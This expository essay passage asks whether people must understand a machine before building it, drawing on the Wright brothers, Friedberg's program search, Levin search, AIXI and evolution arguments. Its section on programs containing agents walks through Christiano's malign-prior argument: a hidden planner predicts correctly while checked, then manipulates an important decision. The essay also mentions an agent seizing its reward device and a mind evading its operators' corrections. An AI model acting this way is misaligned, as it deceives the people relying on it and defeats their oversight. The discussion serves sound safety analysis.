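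To calculate lift, the Wrights used a formula given in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*:

L = C × K × S × V²

Here L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the speed in miles per hour. C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and K is Smeaton's coefficient. The Wrights took C from Lilienthal's tables and used the accepted value of K, 0.005. Their 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing and had to carry a 145-pound pilot. Assuming a lift coefficient of 0.5 and a wind of 22 miles per hour, the formula gives a lift of 200 pounds. With K at 0.0033, the value the Wrights later inferred from their flights, the lift is only 132 pounds, less than the weight of the pilot alone.

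NASA reports that the 1901 glider produced a third of the lift the Wrights had predicted. Correcting K reduces the prediction by only a third, so the actual lift was still half the corrected prediction. The brothers therefore suspected Lilienthal's figures as well. They mounted a model wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel and rode through Dayton, Ohio, to create wind, but they couldn't control the conditions well enough. They then built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end, and two balances to measure lift and drag.

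Between September and December 1901, the Wright brothers made 100 to 200 small wings out of steel strip. After quick tests, they chose about thirty of the best and studied these in detail, changing one feature at a time. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says they studied 38 shapes in detail and tested each at 45 angles, which would make 1,710 combinations. They were surprised to find that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. The tables had probably misled them because their wings were shaped differently from his. They used the new data to design their successful 1902 glider and the propellers of their 1903 aeroplane.

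The Wrights' other achievement was to let the pilot control the aircraft's rotation in all three directions: tilting sideways, pitching the nose up or down, and turning left or right. Most of their rivals wanted an aircraft that would keep itself level. In 1899 the Wrights flew a five-foot kite whose wings they could twist to make it tilt. According to Culick, Wilbur got this idea from watching birds, though Orville contradicted that story some forty years later.

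Neither the Wrights nor any other pioneer wrote down equations for the rotation of an aircraft. As a result, Culick explains, they could not calculate whether a design would be stable, and they didn't realise that a strongly curved wing would cause trouble by tending to pitch the aircraft. He thinks this gap in their knowledge was probably why they mistakenly put the horizontal control surface in front of the wings instead of behind them. In 1986 he was helping to build a replica of the 1903 aeroplane, which had a 12-horsepower engine and stayed up for 12 seconds on its first flight. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Wrights’ Wrongs Fixed Via Computer as Team Builds Replica of Flyer*, that he doubted the original could have reached flying speed without the 27-mile-an-hour wind it faced that day.

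The Wrights also lacked the modern theory of why a wing lifts. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia developed it separately, in papers of 1902 and 1906. They treated the flow past a wing as a straight stream combined with a circulation around the wing, which speeds up the air above and slows the air below. The lift on each foot of wingspan is then the density of the air times the speed of the stream times the strength of the circulation. To find that strength, one assumes that the air leaves the rear edge smoothly. Lilienthal had already stressed that it does so on a good wing, and Culick notes that Lilienthal's results contributed to Kutta's first paper, so measurements helped to produce the theory.

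### Do tables count as understanding?

By Carnot's standard, the Wrights' tables don't count as theory, because the Wrights could not derive any of the numbers in them from the laws of physics. On this reading, the aeroplane, like the steam engine, came before its theory, and both machines are counterexamples to the view that builders need a theory first.

The tables do meet the standard of mechanistic understanding, at least for wings, because the Wrights could look up what a deeper curve or a different angle would do before they built anything. Yudkowsky could then use the same history to support his own view, since the Wrights' gliders disappointed them until they stopped building and found out how wings behave.

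The second reading is better, because a table organised by features of the wing is more than a list of scores. Someone who recorded only that design 71 beat design 70 would not know what to try next. The Wrights also needed some theory to know what to measure. The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, an online museum, points out that earlier experimenters got less useful data because they misunderstood how a wing works in flight. But although the Wrights could predict lift, they didn't understand pitching well enough to calculate it, and their aeroplane still flew. The history is therefore consistent with the claim that builders need to understand something about how the machine works, but it counts against the claim that they need to understand all of it.

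### The concept of lift

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that "birds magically fly". The builder needs the concept of lift to see how something unlike a bird could fly. Yudkowsky had made a similar point a few weeks earlier in *Failure By Analogy* (2008). He argued that the Wrights calculated that their aeroplane would fly, and that the calculation made no reference to birds. Someone who expects a neural network to think because it resembles a brain has no such calculation. He compared this resemblance to a voodoo doll's resemblance to its victim.

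This argument has considerable merit. Cayley's separation of lift from thrust was the sort of insight Yudkowsky had in mind, and it freed inventors from copying flapping wings. The Wrights also ran into the limits of copying without understanding. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, they made working copies of a toy helicopter as boys, but larger versions failed because they didn't know that a model twice the size needs eight times the power.

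The best reply is that the calculation was wrong. The Wrights had the concept of lift and a formula that made no reference to birds, yet their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they expected. They corrected the error through measurement, not through the concept. Some kinds of flight don't require the concept at all. The Montgolfier brothers, who built the first hot-air balloons to carry people, thought that smoke made the balloons rise. Birds were also some help. Lilienthal called his book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*, and a psychology textbook, in Macmillan's *Analogies are often mothers of invention*, credits the Wrights' success to analogies with soaring birds and bicycles. As one of Yudkowsky's commenters noted, analogies are great "guess generators", but checking the guesses takes a different kind of work.

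### The power of engines

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the development of AI, used the same history to argue against the sceptics in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He guessed that the main obstacle to flight had been the power-to-weight ratio of engines, then plotted historical figures for engines alongside the ratio for bird muscle. Engines matched bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. He concluded that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. For AI, he suggested, the corresponding quantities might be the size of a neural network and how long it trains.

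Kokotajlo's other argument answers a common claim that advanced AI must be far off because the brain does something important that nobody knows how to reproduce, such as learning from very few examples. He replied that evolution would have produced a complicated, efficient brain even if a simple network ten times larger could do the same job. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more difficult, and a longer childhood gives an animal more chances to die before it breeds, so natural selection favours clever short cuts. Suppose a brain this mysterious was certain to evolve if AI is hard to build, and 99% likely to evolve if AI is easy. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability that AI is hard to only 50.3%. To make a stronger case, a sceptic has to name a particular ability and show both that AI needs it and that nobody will find out how to provide it soon.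 This seems right, but it only removes a reason for thinking AI is hard, and doesn't show that it is easy.

The argument about engines is weaker, as Kokotajlo recognised when he called the precedent of flight "weak evidence". Culick agrees with him that someone else would have invented the aeroplane if the Wrights had not. But in Culick's view, recent engines had practically solved the problem of power by 1900, leaving the problem of control. More power would not have solved that. Kokotajlo claimed that with engines a hundred times more powerful even a crude design would fly, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight slung low. He wrongly assumed that the low weight would keep it upright, as it does a pendulum. When the craft tilts, the thrust of the rotors tilts with it, and no force turns it upright again. His mistake was about rotation, for which the Wrights had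 no equations. In a later review of his post, Kokotajlo admitted the mistake and said it made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

Insight can also reduce the power a machine needs. The Wrights used their wind-tunnel data to design propellers, and a better propeller gets more thrust from the same engine. So what people knew about propellers and wings partly determined when engines became powerful enough for flight.

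Flight is also only one case. Nuclear fusion looks like a counterexample, since physicists have long known what temperatures and pressures they need but still haven't built a commercial power station. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. So even someone who takes evolution as proof that intelligence can be built, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did, might expect it to be harder to build than a flying machine.

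### Rockets, blimps and the opinions of birds

Rodney Brooks, also a roboticist, draws a different lesson from aircraft. He argues that no amount of improvement turns an aeroplane into a rocket, which works on different principles, and that nobody knows whether human-level intelligence needs the equivalent of a rocket. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* compares the debate over whether AI is like a brain or an algorithm to one over whether aeroplanes are more like birds or blimps, and sides with the brain and the bird. The science historian Matthew Cobb, referring to artificial networks, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". He is right about the wiring, but artificial networks could still resemble brains in other ways, as aeroplanes resemble birds without having feathers.

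In a satire that Boing Boing (2010) excerpted, birds dismiss "artificial flight" because no machine can pass the Tern Test, in which it must convince an average bird that it is a bird too. The joke works because people know they want an aeroplane to carry them through the air. They agree less about what they want from an artificial mind, so it is harder to say which of its differences from the brain matter.

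### What the two machines leave untested

People designed the steam engine and the aeroplane by hand, without automated search. They chose each change to the steam engine, usually for a reason, and could take the engine apart afterwards, although Carnot's remark about improvement by chance makes its history sound like evolution. The Wrights put every part of their aeroplane in place themselves. These cases are evidence about how much theory people need to design something by hand, but they can't show whether a computer could find a working design that nobody understands.

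The steam engine and the aeroplane also had no goals. The Wrights learned through practice to fly an unstable aeroplane whose rotation they could not calculate. This is some evidence that people can control something they only partly understand. But a mind might anticipate its operators' corrections and plan to avoid them, which an aeroplane cannot do.

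## Programs found by random change and by exhaustive enumeration

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, tried to make a computer find its own programs by trial and error. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) reported his view that people who wanted a machine to translate languages or practise a profession would have to either reduce the work to a science exact enough to give the machine precise instructions, or develop a machine that didn't need them. He tried the second approach, so his experiment tests automated search, whereas the steam engine and aeroplane were built by hand.

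### Herman, the Teacher and the Learner

Friedberg invented a very simple computer called Herman and simulated it on a real one, an IBM 704. A program for Herman had 64 instructions, each in its own numbered location. Two other parts of the simulation, the Teacher and the Learner, ran the search:

1. The Learner fills the 64 locations with instructions, which it picks at random to begin with.
2. The Teacher puts some bits in Herman's memory and Herman runs the program. The Teacher then checks whether the right answer has appeared in an assigned place.
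3. The Learner adds this success or failure to a running record for each instruction in the program.
4. For each location, the Learner favours the instruction that has most often been part of a successful program. It also makes random changes.

In ordinary simulated evolution each program gets one score, but Friedberg's Learner scored each instruction separately. Separate scoring works if a good instruction tends to appear in successful programs whatever the other 63 locations contain.

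The tasks involved only a bit or two. One was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and otherwise 0. The machine learned to solve a few such tasks. But Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he wasn't satisfied with how it had succeeded, and that he was as close to his ultimate goal as the first man to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was harsher. He wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that the machine had taken about 1,000 times longer than expected from pure chance. A computer that filled all 64 locations with new random instructions on every trial, and learned nothing from the results, would have finished far sooner.

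The Learner did worse than a machine that doesn't learn from experience because it changed only one instruction at a time, as Friedberg and his colleagues partly recognised. Suppose an early instruction makes Herman jump past 50 of the 64 locations. Changing any of those 50 then has no effect, so more than three quarters of all single changes only repeat the previous experiment. A computer that draws 64 new instructions gets a different program every time.

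Minsky called this difficulty the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. On many hard problems, a small change to a candidate either leaves its performance unchanged or changes it greatly. A search that takes small steps therefore wanders across flat regions, and most of its steps yield no information.

The string of twenty hidden bits was easy to find because each correct bit raised the score by itself. But the instructions in a program depend on each other, so a program with two of the three instructions it needs may score no better than one with none of them.

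A score can also be misleading. A program that always answers 0 gives the right AND for three of the four possible pairs of bits, without reading either bit. If the Teacher picks the pairs at random, this program succeeds about three times out of four, so its instructions get high scores even though none of them helps to compute AND.

### Dividing the problem

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the design by changing how the machine generated and scored instructions. In some runs they also started it with a few useful instructions. According to Minsky, the machine improved but still did a little worse than chance. Machines run without the scoring mechanism generally did worse, so Friedberg and his colleagues concluded that scoring individual instructions can help a machine learn.

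Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had just made the machine take larger and more random steps, which would bring its performance closer to chance whether or not it was learning anything. He wanted to see at least one result that was better than chance before discussing the matter further. This seems fair, because a machine may do better with a scoring mechanism than without one and still be useless.

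In his view, the main trouble was *credit assignment*, working out which of many decisions deserve credit for a success. When a program works, the credit belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, and these groups may be parts of larger ones, so scoring each instruction separately fails to credit the groups.

Friedberg and his colleagues did better when they divided a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order of difficulty. Minsky accepted this as real success, but pointed out that the machine had not used the scores of individual instructions in these runs.

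Howard Campaigne's *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) shows why dividing a problem helps so much. It reports that Friedberg's method made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. A task combining two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million computer hours, or 114 years.

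Suppose that a random program has one chance in 300,000 of doing the first half of a task, and one in 300,000 of doing the second. If the searcher finds out only whether the whole task has succeeded, both halves must be right in the same trial, which takes on average

300,000 × 300,000 = 90 billion trials.

If the searcher can test the halves separately and keep the first while looking for the second, the average is

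300,000 + 300,000 = 600,000 trials.

With a third part, the figures are 27 million billion and 900,000. Dividing a task therefore matters more as the task gets larger. But somebody has to know the task well enough to divide it and test each part.

Minsky wanted builders to prepare a *training sequence*, a series of problems in which the machine could solve each new one by combining methods it had learned earlier. Otherwise, he thought, they would have to give the machine advanced abilities at the start or repeat the "fantastic exploratory processes" that might be found only in the history of evolution. He was therefore defending the economy claim. He also suspected that evolution had quite early developed its own way of dividing problems, through mechanisms such as chromosome crossing-over that handle related genes in groups.

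Minsky was right about Friedberg's machine but too pessimistic about learning in general. He wrote that he was not convinced that gradual, statistical learning should play a central part in AI. It has since become the field's main method. He also agreed with Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, who considered it "extremely doubtful" that "win, lose or draw" contains enough information for a machine to learn a complex game in the time available. The champion Go networks later learned from such results, although they had far more computing power than Newell could have counted on.

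Gradient descent also solves one version of the credit-assignment problem, since it measures each parameter's effect on the error separately. Nobody can do this for Herman, because there is nothing halfway between two instructions. (Some recent systems that evolve code avoid this problem by having a language model propose the changes.) Friedberg's experiment shows that a search can fail badly when small changes in the candidates don't produce small changes in the score, but it doesn't show that every such search will fail.

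### Running every program at once

A more drastic approach is to give up on learning and try every possibility. Minsky remarked that if proposed solutions can be checked, all problems are in one sense trivial, because an exhaustive search will find a solution if one exists. He added that such a search is hopelessly slow for any serious problem. Exploring every line of play in chess would involve about 10^120 choices, which he thought would take impossibly long even for a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy.

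Brute enumeration is also difficult because some programs never stop. A computer that runs each program to the end before starting the next may never get past the first. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a solution in which the computer divides its time among all possible programs, giving a program of length L bits a share of 2^−L.

These shares must not add up to more than 1, so Levin's method uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. For instance, a tiny language might contain only the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. In any such language, the shares never add up to more than 1, even if there are infinitely many programs.

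One simple version of the search works in rounds:

1. In round i, the computer has a budget of 2^i steps.
2. It runs every program of length L, where L is no more than i, for 2^(i−L) steps.
3. It checks anything that a program prints. If the answer is correct, the search ends.
4. Otherwise it starts the next round, with twice the budget.

With the four programs above, round 3 gives them 4, 2, 1 and 1 steps, which uses the budget of 8.

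Now suppose that some program of L bits can produce a correct answer, and have it checked, in t steps. The search ends no later than the first round in which that program gets t steps. Its share is 2^−L, so the round needs a budget of about 2^L × t. The earlier rounds and the rounding up to a power of two add a factor of less than four. Leaving that out, the cost is

2^L × t steps.

If a solution runs in a million steps and a computer performs 10^18 steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, the computing times are as follows.

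| Length of the solution | Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^30 | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^36 | 40 billion years |

On an ordinary processor that does a billion steps per second, even the 40-bit solution would take 35 years to find. The 100-bit solution would take nearly three times the age of the universe on the supercomputer, but 100 bits hold only twelve characters of ordinary text. Even the short code that defines an object-recognising network might be 4,000 characters long. Compressed to two bits per character, it would take up 8,000 bits, and there are 2^8000, or about 10^2408, possible programs of that length.

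Levin search is nevertheless optimal in a technical sense. If the fastest program for solving some kind of problem is 100 bits long, Levin search takes at most about 10^30 times as long as that program (apart from the small factor above). Computer scientists call this multiple a constant because it doesn't grow with the size of the example. They often ignore constants, but this one is too large to ignore in practice.

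The formula also shows roughly how much computing a given amount of understanding saves. Someone who knows enough about a problem to rule out half of the remaining programs saves one bit, which halves the search time. Saving ten bits cuts the time by a factor of about a thousand. One way to use such knowledge is to choose a language in which likely solutions are short. Minsky cites a proposal by John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, to give combinations of functions that have already appeared an early place in the list. Suppose a search has found two useful 40-bit programs. Writing both out in full takes 80 bits, but if the language now has a five-bit name for each, a program that combines them might take only about 15. This is the same saving as in Campaigne's divided task.

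If some program thinks, and someone can write a test that only thinking programs pass, Levin search will eventually return a thinking program, and nobody needs to know how it works. So the necessity claim is false for a builder with unlimited time. This is little help to actual builders, partly because the test may take very long to run. Turing's test requires a human interrogator, and interviewing a trillion candidates, roughly the number of different 40-bit strings, for five minutes each would take about ten million years.

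### AIXI, a formula for an ideal agent

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter used the idea of considering every program to define an intelligent agent, which he called AIXI and first described in 2000. AIXI combines planning with a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s.

Solomonoff's method starts from the Solomonoff prior, also called the *universal prior*, which assigns a probability to every string of bits before any evidence comes in. To see what this probability is, imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The universal prior of a string x is the chance that the resulting program prints x, perhaps followed by more:

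M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and L(p) is the length of p. (To avoid counting the same thing twice, a program ends where the computer has read enough of it to print x.) Short programs dominate the sum. To predict the next bit, one discards all the programs that have already been wrong and lets the rest vote according to their weights.

This method learns quickly. Suppose a program of K bits generates the data. Its weight is 2^−K, and all the weights together are at most 1. Each time the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong bit, so they drop out. After K + 1 mistakes the remaining weight would be less than 2^−K, but the program that generates the data never drops out, and its weight alone is 2^−K. So the vote is wrong at most K times, however long the data continue. If a world follows a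 law that fits into 1,000 bits, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

No computer can run the method exactly, because some programs compute for a very long time before they print another bit, others never do, and no general procedure can distinguish the two.

AIXI applies this to an agent that acts. In each cycle the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter's agent treats every program as a possible world and chooses its behaviour like this:

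1. It keeps all the programs that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took.
2. It gives each such program q a weight of 2^−L(q).
3. For every possible policy π, meaning a complete plan for how to respond to whatever happens, it calculates

   value(π) = Σ 2^−L(q) × R(q, π),

   where R(q, π) is the total reward that the policy would earn in world q up to some fixed date.
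4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest value, and repeats the process in the next cycle.

Nobody can run AIXI either, because it relies on the universal prior, so Hutter also defined a time-limited version, AIXI-tl. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest estimate. A useless program could get its action chosen by printing an enormous estimate, so AIXI-tl first searches for proofs and admits only programs proven never to overestimate their reward. In a loose mathematical sense, it then does at least as well as any program within the limits l and t that it can prove meets this condition.

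Choosing an action this way takes about 2^l × t steps, in addition to the initial search for proofs. If l is 100 and t is a million, the supercomputer in the table would take 40 billion years to choose each action.

AIXI is the closest thing to the short theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky hoped for and Hanson doubted. In a few lines, it defines what it means to act well in any world that a program can describe. But it leaves out everything that makes thinking feasible with limited computing power, such as knowing what to ignore. In this respect it is more like a definition of the correct sum than the rule for carrying digits. A definition lets people recognise a right answer, but they may still have no usable way of finding it. If AIXI counts as understanding intelligence, people can understand intelligence in that sense and still be unable to build anything. The economy claim depends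 on a different kind of understanding, which is knowledge of short cuts.

AIXI does not prove that people can build a mind without understanding it, because nobody can build AIXI. It shows only that the obstacle to building one by enumeration is the amount of computation required, not logic.

Even as a definition, AIXI is incomplete, because it weights possible worlds by program length, which depends on the programming language. If a translator between two languages takes 500 bits, the weight of a program can differ by a factor of up to 2^500. With enough data, the choice of language matters little to a system that only predicts. An agent that acts may do something irreversible before then, because a strange world happens to have a short program in its language. AIXI also maximizes only its reward signal, so its best policy may be to seize the device that sends it.

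### Programs that contain agents

A search over all programs raises a more unusual control problem. The search scores each program by what it prints, and a program may print the right output because it contains an agent whose own goals are served by printing it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign" in this way. He imagined that people collect a sequence of bits from a camera, use the universal prior to predict the next ones, and make economically important decisions on the strength of the predictions. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restated the argument at greater length and added examples. It goes roughly as follows:

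1. Some short programs simulate entire universes, because simple laws can have very complicated results. The universal prior takes account of a program's length but not its running time, so it includes even universes that would take an absurdly long time to simulate.
2. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. Some of them may work out that people elsewhere are relying on the universal prior to make decisions, and may want to influence those people.
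3. To make a prediction, a program must contain a rule that picks out which bits of its universe to print. The beings can work out which places such a rule could specify briefly, and put whatever bits they like there.
4. They copy the camera's record up to the present and go on predicting it correctly. When an important decision comes up, they change the prediction to one that will make people do what they want.

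Until the last step, a program of this kind makes only correct predictions, and so does a program that simply simulates the real world and outputs what the camera records. No test on past data can distinguish them, so the prediction for the last step depends only on which program has more weight.

Christiano argues that the honest program need not win, even though it is more direct, because most of its length goes on specifying the camera. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also pick out one device, at one time and place, in an enormous universe. The beings don't need a program that spells this out, because they can reason about which predictions matter and aim at those. But they have to divide their efforts among many possible targets, which lowers the weight of their prediction for any one of them.

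Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose the laws of either universe take 300 bits and specifying the camera takes another 200, so the honest program has 500 bits. Suppose also that the beings' output rule takes 50 bits and that dividing their efforts among targets adds the equivalent of 100. Their total is 450 bits, which gives the manipulated prediction 2^50, or about a million billion, times as much weight as the honest one. If the division among targets adds 200 bits instead, the total is 550 and the honest prediction gets more weight by the same factor. Nobody knows how to estimate these numbers to within 50 bits, so the argument gives a reason to distrust the universal prior but doesn't prove that it would mislead anyone.

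A common objection is that such a prediction would not be a mistake. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why he used to hold this view. He thought that the universal prior described correct reasoning, and that if correct reasoning suggests we may be living in a simulation whose owners are about to interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, not call it an attack. Wyeth has since changed his mind somewhat. The objection is convincing only to someone who accepts the universal prior as the right measure of likelihood. Someone who considers program length just a convenient stand-in for plausibility can consistently say that the prior gives these simulations too much weight.

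The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, asks how the beings could know what to write. They live inside a program that an ordinary computer could run, given enough time, but no computer can compute the universal prior. To manipulate it, they would have to understand it "well enough for control purposes" with much less computing power than using it requires. The blogger thinks that such a gap may be possible but that the argument depends on it. A commenter replied that gaps like this are everywhere, since some algorithms solve a problem far more efficiently than others. In the commenter's view, the beings would only need a more efficient method of prediction than the search that contains them.

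The commenter has the stronger argument, at least on whether a gap can exist. Mathematicians prove theorems about AIXI without being able to run it, and a chess player can predict that a perfect opponent won't give away a queen for nothing. But manipulating a particular decision takes much more detailed knowledge than a general theorem provides, and it is still unclear whether the beings could have that knowledge.

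Another reply is that nobody will use the universal prior, and that any practical search must take account of running time. In Levin search, doubling a program's running time makes it as hard to find as adding one bit to its length. Simulating a universe for 10^100 steps therefore adds the equivalent of 332 bits. That would eliminate most simulated civilisations, but also the non-malign program that simulates all of physics to find one camera, leaving only programs that take short cuts. Some of these might still contain an agent, if reasoning is an efficient way to predict. Others have debated how much this matters. LessWrong's list of malign prior arguments includes a 2022 post in which Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but calls it "not a big deal", and a 2024 post in which David Matolcsi treats Christiano's argument as a special case of a simpler one.

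One part of Christiano's argument doesn't depend on other universes. If a task is hard enough, the best program a search can find may be one that reasons and plans, even if the people running the search only wanted predictions. A program that plans has some aim, and many aims would lead it to give correct answers while somebody is checking. Friedberg's 64 instructions were too few for such a program, and no enumeration that people can run will reach one, so neither method provides an example. But the argument applies to any search powerful enough to find a planner. A longer test of the same kind would not necessarily reveal the aim, but someone who understood the program's mechanism might find it before it made a difference.

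## Natural selection on Earth as proof and as a computing budget

Unlike any enumeration that people can run, natural selection has already produced brains that reason and plan. Some writers take this as a reason to expect thinking machines. Moravec has argued since 1976 roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced intelligence in several separate groups of animals.
2. Human engineers are already far better than evolution at some things, and will probably overtake it at the rest before long.
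3. So engineers can expect to produce intelligence fairly soon, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a shorter version in 2010:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical processes, without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
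3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers's first premise shows that a mind can arise before anyone understands it, and Yudkowsky conceded that evolving an AI would eventually work. The words "before long" are harder to justify, because they depend on how much computation the process would need.

Two writers on the long-term future, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find two different arguments behind Chalmers's second premise. The *argument from problem difficulty* treats evolution as evidence about how hard the task is, whatever method engineers use:

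1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it is not very hard for evolutionary processes to produce human intelligence.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps the first two premises but has engineers copy evolution's method. Its other premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to run as much selection as our ancestors went through, but on a human timescale.

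The argument from problem difficulty depends on optimism about engineers, which evolution can't justify. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough optimism wouldn't need evolution, since clever engineers might solve even problems that blind selection could not. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for people. He treats evolution's success as an upper bound on the difficulty for engineers, who can plan and use theory. But if evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, the bound is too high to be useful.

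### Why every civilisation finds that it evolved

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In the *non-hard* scenario, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce a species as intelligent as ours. In the *hard* scenario, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces an intelligent species.

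Astronomers on any planet will find that evolution produced them, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. This is an *observation selection effect*, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to observe that it didn't. Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar of bats. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it is good evidence that it isn't. But we would find human intelligence here however hard it was to evolve.

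How much the selection effect matters depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

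Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. One possible reference class is everybody God creates. With that choice, all of its members are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails. Your room number therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

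The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails produces a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so the two outcomes become equally likely.

In the case of evolution, if we use self-sampling with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence doesn't help us choose between the scenarios, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Self-indication overwhelmingly favors the non-hard scenario, because that scenario contains 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Even if all the other evidence made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times as probable as the non-hard one, the non-hard one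 would still end up 10^976 times as probable as the hard one.

The self-indication assumption doesn't simply favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce them, and alien civilisations might have settled on Earth before we appeared. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under this assumption intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as in the hard scenario.

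Self-indication can settle a question about biology without any fossil evidence, which is suspicious. The same assumption also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as one starts with any probability above zero that it does. Some philosophers accept this result, but anyone who doesn't will need evidence from the history of life to answer the biological question.

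### Octopuses, crows and combination locks

The selection effect guarantees only that every step necessary for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, so biologists can learn something from abilities that evolved more than once.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, and can remember, communicate by sight and use tools. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and one crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools too. Apparently, getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's abilities did not take extraordinary luck.

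Shulman and Bostrom give reasons for caution. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution cannot extend to human level, just as a chess program can play brilliantly but cannot easily learn to do anything else. The common ancestor may also have had some lucky feature that made all these brains possible. Eyes evolved in many groups of animals, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins and some control genes that the common ancestor already had. They say that nervous systems evolved only once.

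Human-level intelligence evolved only once on Earth, but this is weaker evidence that it is hard to evolve than it looks. The first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so, as humans did by becoming the dominant tool-users and causing many extinctions. Most civilisations would then be alone on their planets even if intelligence were easy to evolve.

The timing of evolution on Earth provides more evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably become uninhabitable in roughly another billion years, when the growing heat of the Sun evaporates the oceans. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from such figures that intelligence is rare. He saw no obvious reason why the average time evolution needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so he thought it was more likely to be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we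 would expect to have appeared much earlier. It is therefore probably far longer, which means that most planets like ours never produce a civilisation.

Carter's reasoning also limits how many lucky steps evolution could have needed. Call a step *hard* if, on average, it takes longer than the whole habitable period of the planet. The chance of completing n such steps, one after another, by time t is proportional to t^n. Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and humans appeared after 4.4 billion, or 80% of that time. On planets where intelligence does evolve, the chance that it does so this early is then

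0.8^n.

For seven steps, this probability is 21%, the figure Hanson reached in 1998. For twenty steps it is about 1%, and for a hundred it is about two in ten billion. So our ancestors probably did not need hundreds of hard steps, although they may have needed a few.

The dates of evolutionary steps don't show how hard each step was. Hanson gives the example of someone with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 0.01 hours on average and the hardest takes 100. In the attempts that succeed within the hour, the three hardest locks each take about the same time, between a quarter and a third of an hour. A lock that normally takes a million years would also take about that long in the successful attempts. A single evolutionary step with a chance of one in 10^1000 is therefore compatible with everything in the fossil record.

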